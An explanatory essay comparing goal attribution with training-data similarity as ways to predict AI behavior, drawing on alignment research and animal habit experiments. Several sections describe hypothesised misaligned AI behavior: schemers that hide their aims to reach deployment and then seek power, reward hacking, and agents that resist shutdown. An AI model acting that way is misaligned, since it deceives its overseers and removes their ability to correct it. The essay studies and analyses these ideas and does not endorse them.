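# Experiments that test whether goals or training data better predict AI behavior

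## Two ways to predict how a trained AI system will behave

Developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback, test it in situations they can set up beforehand, and then release it into new ones. There are two broad ways to predict what it will do in those new situations. Goal attribution means assigning the system a goal and working out which actions would achieve it. Data-similarity prediction means finding the training situations that the new one most resembles and considering what the system learned to do in those. The two methods often give the same prediction, so ordinary use of a system provides little evidence about which is better.

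Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) illustrates the difference with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules, looks ahead through every legal move and reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result, a procedure called minimax. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every possible board. If the table was filled in well, the two programs play identically. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program keeps making its old moves and, Shah writes, loses to "any opponent with half a brain".

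Under the new rules, the prediction "it will do whatever wins" would be right only for the minimax program, and "it will do what it did on this board last time" would be right only for the table. An observer could not have told the two programs apart from any number of games played under the old rules.

Predictions based on goals can also fail when an observer attributes the wrong goal to a program. Suppose a third program looks ahead as thoroughly as the minimax program, but its programmer hard-coded the old winning condition instead of having it read the rules. After the reversal, it would play skillfully for a result that now counts as a loss. It pursues a goal as consistently as the minimax program does, but an observer who assumed that goal was winning would predict the wrong moves.

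### What training does

Each of these programs has a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. Programmers wrote the tic-tac-toe policies by hand. A neural network gets its policy from training, in which an automatic procedure makes many small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In reinforcement learning, the procedure uses a numerical score, the reward, to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely.

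Developers train language models in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the first and most computer-intensive stage, in which a model spends weeks or months learning patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Fine-tuning then adapts the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers usually add reinforcement learning as well. The "training data" for such a model therefore includes much more than the fine-tuning data, and a situation that never came up in fine-tuning may still resemble something in the pretraining text.

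Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system meets after training differ from the ones it trained on. Some systems stop working properly under it. Others stay competent but pursue the wrong outcome. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the system learned a goal that fitted its training data but carries over badly to new data. This definition assumes goal attribution, whereas someone who prefers data-similarity prediction would describe the same failure as a habit triggered in the wrong situation.

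### The case for goals

A goal can be a short description of a program's behavior. A full description of the table program could run to thousands of entries, since nine squares with three possible contents each give at most 19,683 boards. The four words "it tries to win" describe the minimax program, and they still apply when the rules change.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make the same point in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, using an example about bears in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. An observer who describes the bear this way can reasonably guess how bears will act as the climate changes, without knowing anything about what happens in a bear's brain. Attributing goals in this "as if" sense is a way to forecast behavior, and it can succeed whether or not the system contains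 anything like a goal.

The larger advantage of predicting from goals is that an observer can anticipate means the system has never used before. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy distinguish terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to an end. Shah illustrates instrumental behavior with an old line from the AI risk literature, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even if a coffee-fetching robot has never met a person who was about to switch it off, an observer can predict from its goal that it will try to stop that person, provided the robot understands what the switch does. Its record of fetching coffee offers no obvious basis for that prediction. Many of the gravest predictions about advanced AI also infer new behavior from a goal, which is a good part of why people care how far goal attribution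 can be trusted.

Explaining behavior by a goal is informative only if some goals are excluded. Any behavior maximizes the goal "do exactly what this system does", and the table program could count as pursuing the goal of following its table. Shah excluded such goals but admitted having no theoretical way to draw the line. Later work on formal measures of goal-directedness has tried to provide one. As a working rule, a goal should be simpler than the behavior it explains and should help predict what the system will do in cases the observer has not yet seen.

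### The case for training data

Data similarity is a better basis for prediction than the lookup table makes it seem, because trained networks learn rules of varying breadth instead of storing one response per situation. A forecaster who knows how a network was trained can often say where those rules will hold. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself. An observer who knew this could infer that the system had probably never encountered certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and would handle them badly. The observer could not infer this weakness just from knowing that the system tries to win.

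From such cases, Shah suspects more generally that people tend to describe a thing as pursuing a goal when they have no better model of it, and drop the description once they understand how it works. For instance, a biologist can predict how fast a species will change by using the mathematics of natural selection, but not by treating evolution as an optimizer of reproductive success. If so, describing a system as having a goal may reflect the observer's ignorance more than any fact about the system.

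Uneven performance is the other main piece of evidence. In 2025 the best AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, yet Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. It is hard to predict that pattern by assuming a system has one goal and general competence. A defender of goal-based prediction can fairly answer that the system's goal is consistent even though its abilities are uneven. But the prediction then depends on knowing which abilities the system has, and the natural place to look for that is its training.

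Predictions based on similarity to the training data can also become untestable, because two situations can be alike in some respects and different in others. If the rules of tic-tac-toe change, a board with the same marks looks the same as before but poses a quite different problem. A forecaster who can choose which similarity matters after seeing the result can explain any result. If similarity is defined broadly enough to include "situations in which the same outcome was at stake", predicting from similarity becomes equivalent to attributing a goal.

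### Inner alignment and Turner's objection

The current form of the dispute comes from research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A neural network may be like the cap, or it may run its own search over possible plans, guided by an objective that training happened to produce.

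If networks that search exist, alignment splits into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means getting the network's internal objective to match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward. In later mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might reliably head for either. The thought experiment shows how one training record can fit two goals, but it does not distinguish goals from habits, because a learned tendency to steer toward red patches could produce the same path as a search for red things.

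In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputes the assumption that training tends to install its own objective. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, which are recognizing trash, moving toward it, and closing the gripper. Thoughts about the button played no part, so there is no particular reason for them to grow stronger. Turner grants that developers select for systems that get high reward, but replies that they select just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the only rewarded spot in a maze is also the only red object, selection favors agents that reach the spot and agents that reach red things as much as it favors agents that care about reward. Some proofs show that certain algorithms converge on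 the reward-maximizing policy, but Turner argues that they don't settle the matter because they require far more exploration than any agent could survive in the real world.

A second essay, Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), compares the training score to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it carves. On this view, the score shapes a collection of influences on the system's decisions, each active in some contexts but not in others. For example, a person's desire to do well at school affects what they do when they have homework, but may not affect what they eat for lunch.

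The argument in Turner's July essay counts heavily against reading a system's goal straight off its reward function. In 2023, however, Turner added a note limiting the argument to reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it now commonly does. Turner still uses goals and instrumental reasoning to predict behavior. The essay predicts that an intelligent trash-collecting robot would leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and less trash would get collected. Turner disagrees with Hubinger and colleagues about which goals training produces and how far each one extends.

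### Different motives, same training record

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a framework that covers both goals and habits. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the system that influences the system's behavior. Training strengthens a pattern when the actions it causes lead to that strengthening. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favors actions because they are predicted to bring about some result, which can be anything from long-term power to a closing bracket after an opening one.

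Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that grades its work. A reward-seeker would do well in this training because it pursues reward. So would a schemer, which has a long-term aim, such as a world with more paperclips, and collects reward in order to reach deployment with its influence intact. A kludge, their term for a bundle of narrow motives, could do as well as either if its motives were to pass the tests, flatter the grader, and exploit any faulty test. Some of the motives in a kludge may be prohibitions or rote routines that don't aim at any outcome. A kludge made up entirely of these is very close to what someone who predicts behavior from similarity to the training data would expect.

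These systems behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose that developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker takes the offer, even though taking it will prompt the developers to train the tendency away. A schemer has reason to refuse so that it stays undetected. The bundle's response depends on which of its motives the offer triggers. In deployment, Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer to seek long-term power, since power serves almost any long-term aim, while a bundle might behave much as it did in training. They add that some bundles, despite their narrow origins, would also seize control if the chance arose.

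The main argument against expecting a bundle of narrow motives is that such bundles cope badly with novelty during training itself. Whenever the agent has no narrow motive that fits a training environment but can work out what would score well there, training strengthens the general motive that used that knowledge. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each is enough. Narrow routines also run faster. What an observer should expect therefore depends partly on how varied the training was, and predictions based on goals should become more accurate relative to the alternative as that variety grows.

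Mallen and Shlegeris think, however, that many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried some forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Training cannot strengthen behavior a model never tries, so the model stays closer to how it behaved after pretraining. They also concede that their framework will help little if each step of training depends heavily on the steps before it. For example, if early penalties teach a model to avoid a crude hack, it might never discover a subtler version that scores higher.

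In *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, Brown and Young (2026) propose using a system's training history to predict which goals it forms, then using those goals to predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations. They treat a goal as a compressed description that is justified only if it predicts well. If this works for large language models, which they have not yet shown, training data and goals would be successive steps in one forecast rather than competing ways to predict behavior.

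### Why good training results leave the question open

A high score in training shows that a system has some policy that does well there. It rules out only motives that would have led to low scores. Brown and Young call the remaining ambiguity, in which the same behavior fits several conflicting motives, behavioral degeneracy. More results of the same kind do not reduce it, just as more games under the old rules would not have exposed the lookup table.

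Bellot and colleagues proved that the problem persists even under assumptions that strongly favor goal attribution. They suppose that the observer knows what the agent is maximizing, that the agent always picks the decision it expects to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are exactly right in the training environment. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In training, A succeeds for 60 percent of patients and B for 40 percent, so the system prefers A. It must then treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models of the disease that both reproduce the training statistics perfectly. Under the first, A succeeds for 80 percent of the new patients and B for 20 percent. Under the second, A succeeds for 40 percent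 and B for 80 percent. The observer cannot tell from the system's past behavior which model it has internalized, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose, even though its goal is known and has not changed.

In this example, the training record narrows the possible range of the system's estimate of A's advantage over B, measured as a difference in success rates, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Both choices remain possible. In the general result, an observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision when the new condition was already common in training. Even a system that ideally pursues a known goal is therefore easiest to predict close to its training data, as is a system that acts out of habit.

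## When the two predictions differ, and what behavior can prove

Finding out which method predicts better requires a discriminating test, a situation where goal attribution and data-similarity prediction assign clearly different probabilities to the same behavior. Reversing the rules of tic-tac-toe was such a test for the minimax program and the lookup table. Predictions about trained systems are seldom that definite, so a result usually shifts the odds between the two accounts without settling the question.

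The Bayes factor measures that shift. It is the probability of the observed result under one account divided by its probability under the other. A Bayes factor of 1 means the result was equally likely under both accounts, so it does not favor either one.

### The ladder example

Suppose developers train an agent to reach a target in a series of rooms, and it never uses a ladder during training. They then place it in a new room where climbing a ladder would help it reach the target. An observer who thinks the agent's goal is to reach the target puts the probability that it will use the ladder at 0.8, allowing for some chance that it doesn't understand what ladders are for. An observer who predicts from the training data puts it at 0.1, since nothing in training taught the agent to climb.

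If the agent uses the ladder, that result is eight times as probable on the goal account as on the data account (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If it doesn't, the result is 4.5 times as probable on the data account (0.9 ÷ 0.2). Over independent trials, these factors multiply. Six uses in ten trials give 8⁶ × (2/9)⁴, which favors the goal account by about 640 to 1. Three uses give 8³ × (2/9)⁷, which favors the data account by about 73 to 1. Four uses favor the data account by only about 2 to 1, and five favor the goal account by about 18 to 1.

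An observer gets the final odds by multiplying the Bayes factor by their prior odds. Someone who first thought the data account 100 times more likely would think the goal account about six times more likely after seeing six uses in ten.

A large Bayes factor also doesn't mean that the winning account is right. On the goal account, the chance of exactly six uses in ten is only about 9 percent, and it wins because the chance on the data account is about 1 in 7,000. A third account, on which the agent climbs unfamiliar objects half the time whether or not climbing helps, puts the chance at about 21 percent, so it beats the goal account by more than 2 to 1. An experimenter could check this third account with a usefulness control, a matched room in which the ladder is still there but no longer helps. Calculating a Bayes factor also requires definite probabilities, so a prediction that the agent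 "might" use the ladder can't be tested this way.

### Why ten runs are not ten tests

The figure of 640 to 1 holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the developers run one agent ten times in the same room, and its policy always picks the same action in the same situation. It will use the ladder every time or never. If it uses the ladder every time, multiplying the factors would give 8¹⁰, or more than a billion to one. But once the first result is known, the other nine are certain under both accounts, so the correct Bayes factor is 8.

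When a policy is partly random, as many are, repeated runs measure more precisely how often the agent uses the ladder in that room, but they don't show why. The ladder might stand where the exit stood in most training rooms, so that the agent walks into it out of habit, and every run in that room would share this coincidence.

Rooms that differ in layout, appearance and the position of the ladder come closer to independent tests. But the same network makes every choice, so its quirks may affect its choices in all ten rooms. To test whether a training method produces agents whose goals predict their behavior, the experimenter needs several agents trained separately.

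### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned a similar comparison into a general procedure. It describes a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal. Each description covers many specific hypotheses. The procedure starts with even odds between the two descriptions, averages over the hypotheses to find how probable the observed behavior was under each description, and updates the odds with Bayes' rule.

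They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that choose a direction based on what is directly in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took an optimal step toward it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the likelihoods favored a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored an agent by about 940 to 1. A meandering route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, favored an agent by almost 100,000 to 1. That balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it even by a poor route was strong evidence of an agent.

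Two other paths show how much the result depends on the hypotheses an observer allows. When the triangle moved at random, the procedure gave a 92 percent probability that it was a device, although neither description fitted well. On the other path, the triangle headed toward one balloon and then turned toward another. The device description was clearly more probable if the agent hypotheses allowed only one fixed goal, but the agent description became overwhelmingly more probable for the same path once Orseau and colleagues let the goal change occasionally.

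The device description is also a weaker alternative to goal-based prediction than data-similarity prediction is. It spreads probability over about 10¹⁴ possible rules, before allowing for errors, and gives no extra weight to rules that training would have taught. A forecaster who knew the system's training history could predict its behavior much better. Evidence that a system looks more like an agent than a device is therefore not yet evidence that its goals predict its behavior better than its training does.

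### Changing what actions do

Past behavior can also look purposeful by chance. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing water flow, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

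Their main example is a mouse on a patch of ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse reaches the side it chose three times in four and otherwise slips to the other side, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time and choosing left 30 percent. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the opposite side three times in four, choosing left succeeds 70 percent of the time, even though the cheese is still just as likely to be on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should switch to choosing left, while one with a habit of going right should keep choosing right. This is a good test for telling the two apart because the scene looks the same and only the effects of the actions differ.

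The condition that the mouse knows about the change is important. Kenton and colleagues point out that most systems trained by reinforcement learning would adopt a new policy only if someone retrained them. By their definition, the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually does not. Similarly, if a thermostat's heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would keep operating as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

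An experimenter who retrains a system after each change learns little about whether it plans or acts from habit, because retraining would correct a bad habit too. The weights have to stay fixed, and the system has to learn of the change from what it observes or is told. A language model can read about a new rule in its instructions and act on it without retraining. If it does, its behavior is at least partly sensitive to consequences.

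### Scoring how well a goal predicts

The definition in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score for how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The observer may assume any level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, and otherwise assumes that the choices are as random as that level allows.

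In their example, a mouse moves toward some cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score is the average log Bayes factor per decision, so 0.19 means that each decision multiplies the odds in favor of the goal over coin-flipping by about 1.2 on average. Ten independent decisions, eight of them toward the cheese, would raise even odds to about 7 to 1.

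The score is measured against a coin flip, so it can't distinguish a goal from a trained habit. A mouse that had been trained to turn toward the smell, and did so four times in five, would also score 0.19. To compare goals with training data, an experimenter would have to replace the coin flip with a serious forecast based on the training.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the score in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because many other policies would also have reached it. Success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system was trying to succeed, so a good test should use an outcome that would rarely happen by accident.

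One of their theorems applies to the ladder. If a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system will look at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate state as toward the outcome. When the ladder is the only way to the target, an agent that wants the target and an agent that just wants to be high up will both climb it. The experimenter has to move the target somewhere else to tell them apart.

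The score depends on the situations in which the observer measures it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them to different parts of the environment. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text would be uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals, which keep predicting behavior when conditions change, from spurious ones that only happened to fit.

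### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Even if a system pursues a goal, its behavior may not reveal which one. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer a reward function from the behavior of an agent that maximizes it. Its basic difficulty is that every policy is optimal for some reward function. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all policies equally good, so no behavior can refute it.

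*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the difficulty into two parts, one of which it calls representational. This part includes the constant reward and changes of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it affects predictions only in the case of the constant reward.

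The other part, experimental unidentifiability, does matter for prediction. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y along the way. An observer can distinguish these possibilities by moving the walls, but not by watching the agent for longer in the same maze. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it values y, and the observer has also learned something about how much.

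With complete freedom to redesign the environment, an experimenter can remove this ambiguity entirely. Amin and Singh prove it with a procedure in two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, which of the two to stay in. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state, so ten rounds are enough to find the best of 1,024 states. The same method finds the worst.
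2. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter finds how much the state is worth on a scale from worst to best.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. Real experimenters have much less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze, where the most rewarding square was worth 10. When the experimenter saw the agent in a single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards averaged more than 5, even with the best of the methods they tried.

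These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, wants the same things in all of them, and understands each new layout. They therefore show which goal to attribute to the agent only if attributing one is correct. The same reasoning can test whether it is. An agent driven by habit may choose x over y in one maze and y over x in another where the costs are the same. As such contradictions accumulate, fewer reward functions fit all of the agent's choices, and eventually only the constant reward may be left, which predicts nothing. Some reward can always explain behavior in a single environment, but a system fails the test if no informative reward explains its behavior across many.

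### Known goals and unknown beliefs

The medical example from Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict whether it will choose treatment A or B for patients taking a second drug.

In training, 40 percent of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment A succeeded for all of them and B for half. Nobody has observed how the other 60 percent would respond at that blood pressure. If the system believes that A would fail for all of those patients and B would succeed, it expects A to work for 40 percent of people taking the drug and B for 80 percent. If it believes the opposite, it expects A to work for everyone and B for 20 percent. A's advantage can therefore range from −0.4 to 0.8. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them,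 A would have stayed ahead even in the worst case, and the observer could have ruled out B.

Bellot and colleagues went on to weaken their assumptions one at a time. The range widens in every case:

| What the observer knows or assumes | Lowest possible advantage of A | Highest possible advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs match the training environment exactly, and the new condition is known | −0.4 | 0.8 |
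| Its beliefs may differ from the training statistics by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with at least 90 percent of the recorded successes | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| The new patients are older and 90 percent of them have the relevant blood pressure, but the reason is unknown | −0.55 | 1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | 1 |

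The range for older patients may be wider than necessary, because the method used there does not always find the tightest limits. The last row is an example of a general theorem. If the only information available to the observer and the system is that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, then the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much earlier behavior they have seen. But seeing the system act in several environments can narrow the range.

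In the ladder test, the goal account's prediction of 0.8 depends on an estimate of what the agent believes as well as what it wants. An agent that wants the target may walk past the ladder because it has learned a false model of ladders. Someone defending the goal account could always offer this explanation afterward, so it counts only if separate evidence shows that the agent misunderstands ladders.

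### From possible goals to shutdown avoidance

An observer who cannot tell which goal a system learned might still be able to predict behavior that nearly all the candidate goals favor. The argument goes back to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019), which found that in many environments most reward functions favor staying alive and keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to decision-makers that are far from optimal, as long as changing their goal readily changes their choices.

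*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applied this reasoning to trained systems. It defines the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. For example, if a game always places a coin at the end of the level, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

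Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and neither choice leads to a state it visited in training.

1. Training placed no constraint on how much the agent values these new states. If a goal is in the set, then shuffling the values it gives to the new states produces another goal in the set.
2. Take any goal for which shutting down is best. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some of the other states again and again. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutdown can be best only if it is worth more than any of those repeatable states.
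3. Swap the value of shutdown with the value of one repeatable state. The agent can now collect the higher value repeatedly, so it prefers to carry on.
4. If there are n repeatable states, each goal that favors shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favor avoiding it. At least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

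Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

In an exchange with Krakovna, Turner objected that the uniform assumption is already known to predict badly. Turner's example was a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Almost all the goals compatible with that training would have nothing to do with the cheese or the corner in new mazes, because training did not constrain the values they assign there. A uniform draw therefore gave almost no probability to what the network did, which was to head for the top right and sometimes for the cheese. Turner had predicted roughly this behavior in advance by assuming the network would pick up motivations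 tied to whatever had regularly accompanied reward, so the Bayes factor was heavily against the uniform draw.

Krakovna agreed that the compatible set does not predict how a network will generalize in most respects, but replied that the argument only needs to predict power-seeking. Motivations tied to things that accompany reward would probably produce some power-seeking too. Krakovna added that the result concerns standard reinforcement learning and was not meant for language models. Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions and still considers power-seeking reasonably likely, but finds the argument weaker because its assumptions are improbable.

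The objection seems right about the number. The share n/(n+1) is a proportion of goals, and it can be read as a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each goal. A forecaster who relies on training data expects some goals to be more likely than others, since networks tend to apply what they learned to states that resemble those seen in training. If the minority of goals that accept shutdown had a combined probability of one half, the chance of avoiding shutdown would also be one half, however large n was. Krakovna's reply preserves the qualitative prediction but does not supply a figure. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about such theorems in general. It argues that results that need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment lend only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range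 of goals, and that these results are more likely to predict behavior when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticize the measure by MacDermott and colleagues.

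In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, no choice makes a difference. A mouse looking for cheese in a grid with no cheese behaves just like one wandering at random, and so does a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. The measure gives a score of zero in the grid without cheese, which seems right. When every action leads to the same outcome, an observer has no evidence about whether the mouse wanted that outcome, and the Bayes factor is 1. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero score but object that it is also the highest score any behavior could get in that grid. The problem in these examples is the test situation, which an experimenter can change, for instance by adding cheese to the grid.

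Their argument about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger. Each description can be made finer without end, and the mouse's behavior in the original grid fits them all equally well. No measurement could therefore identify the mouse's one true goal. But predicting its behavior doesn't require finding one. Two descriptions that lead to the same forecasts in every situation of interest are equally useful, and where their forecasts differ, an experimenter can test them by swapping the cheese for bread.

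Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the move is a bluff or a mistake, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it very hard in practice to derive exact predictions from goals when many agents interact, but researchers can still make rougher predictions and check them.

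In their one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that goals are not directly encoded in weights. The result covers only very simple networks and two kinds of classifier. It is also weak evidence against behavioral tests, since giving each network examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

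Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to treating the measures as useful tools whose assumptions should be stated plainly. They also accept that several descriptions of a system's goals can be valid together if each predicts successfully. Orseau and colleagues had already conceded something similar when they called their definition of agency relative, because the result depends on the observer's background knowledge.

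This criticism doesn't undermine comparing predictions, because a Bayes factor compares two forecasts rather than measuring a property of the system. Two observers who disagree about whether a mouse really wants anything will still calculate the same Bayes factor from the same pair of forecasts and the same result. But they can't conclude that the system has a goal just because that goal predicted its behavior better. If "it wants cheese" and "it wants food" both predict a mouse's route through a new maze better than its training history does, the result favors goal attribution, even though it doesn't settle which goal to attribute. A later test with bread could help distinguish between the two.

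## Experiments on animals and infants that separate goals from habits

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals long before anyone faced it with neural networks. A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may press to get the food, or because pressing in that box has been rewarded before. Both explanations predict the same behavior until an experimenter changes the food or the lever.

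### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of whatever an action produces. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned and a control group averse to the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

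Testing without food is essential. If each press had delivered a spoiled pellet, even a rat acting purely from habit would have learned from the bad results to stop. Without food, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: pressing brings these pellets, and these pellets are now unpleasant.

A later experiment shows why this precaution matters. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats got an injection that made them ill right after they drank the solution. The others got the injection six hours later, which left the sugar's value intact. In a test without sugar, the rats made ill right after drinking did less of the second action but just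 as much of the first. When the sugar returned, they soon cut back on both. If the rats had been tested only with sugar, both actions would have looked sensitive to its value from the start.

In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again before the test was enough to reduce the first action. A rat may need to discover that it now dislikes a food before it can act on that dislike, so continued pressing can reflect ignorance as well as habit. A drop in pressing doesn't prove that the rat is pursuing a goal, either. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which cues associated with the reward drive behavior, rather than to how much the rat values what the action produces.

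### Does practice turn goals into habits?

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food that has been devalued, but after extensive training they may keep pressing as much as before. Psychologists usually conclude that the lever and its surroundings now trigger the response automatically. If so, the rat's goal predicts its behavior best at first, but with enough practice its training becomes the better predictor.

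However, the effect is not reliable. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies found no such change even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk some, after at least 100 training sessions.

The evidence that longer training produces habits is even weaker in humans. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which it failed to do so. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials per signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal that had protected it. Students who had practiced more were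 no more likely to press it. Two other experiments failed to reproduce the one earlier human study that had found that extra training produced habits, in which people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one snack until they were full.

Two later groups also failed to reproduce the snack result, but noticed that most participants kept responding for the snack they had just filled up on. They suggested that the task creates habits within a single day, so extra training adds nothing. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. Their experiment used money instead of snacks, so that responding for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Of 107 students, 71 adjusted strongly. Contrary to what habit theory predicts, strong adjustment was more common after longer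 training, with 40 of the 52 students who trained for three days adjusting strongly, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

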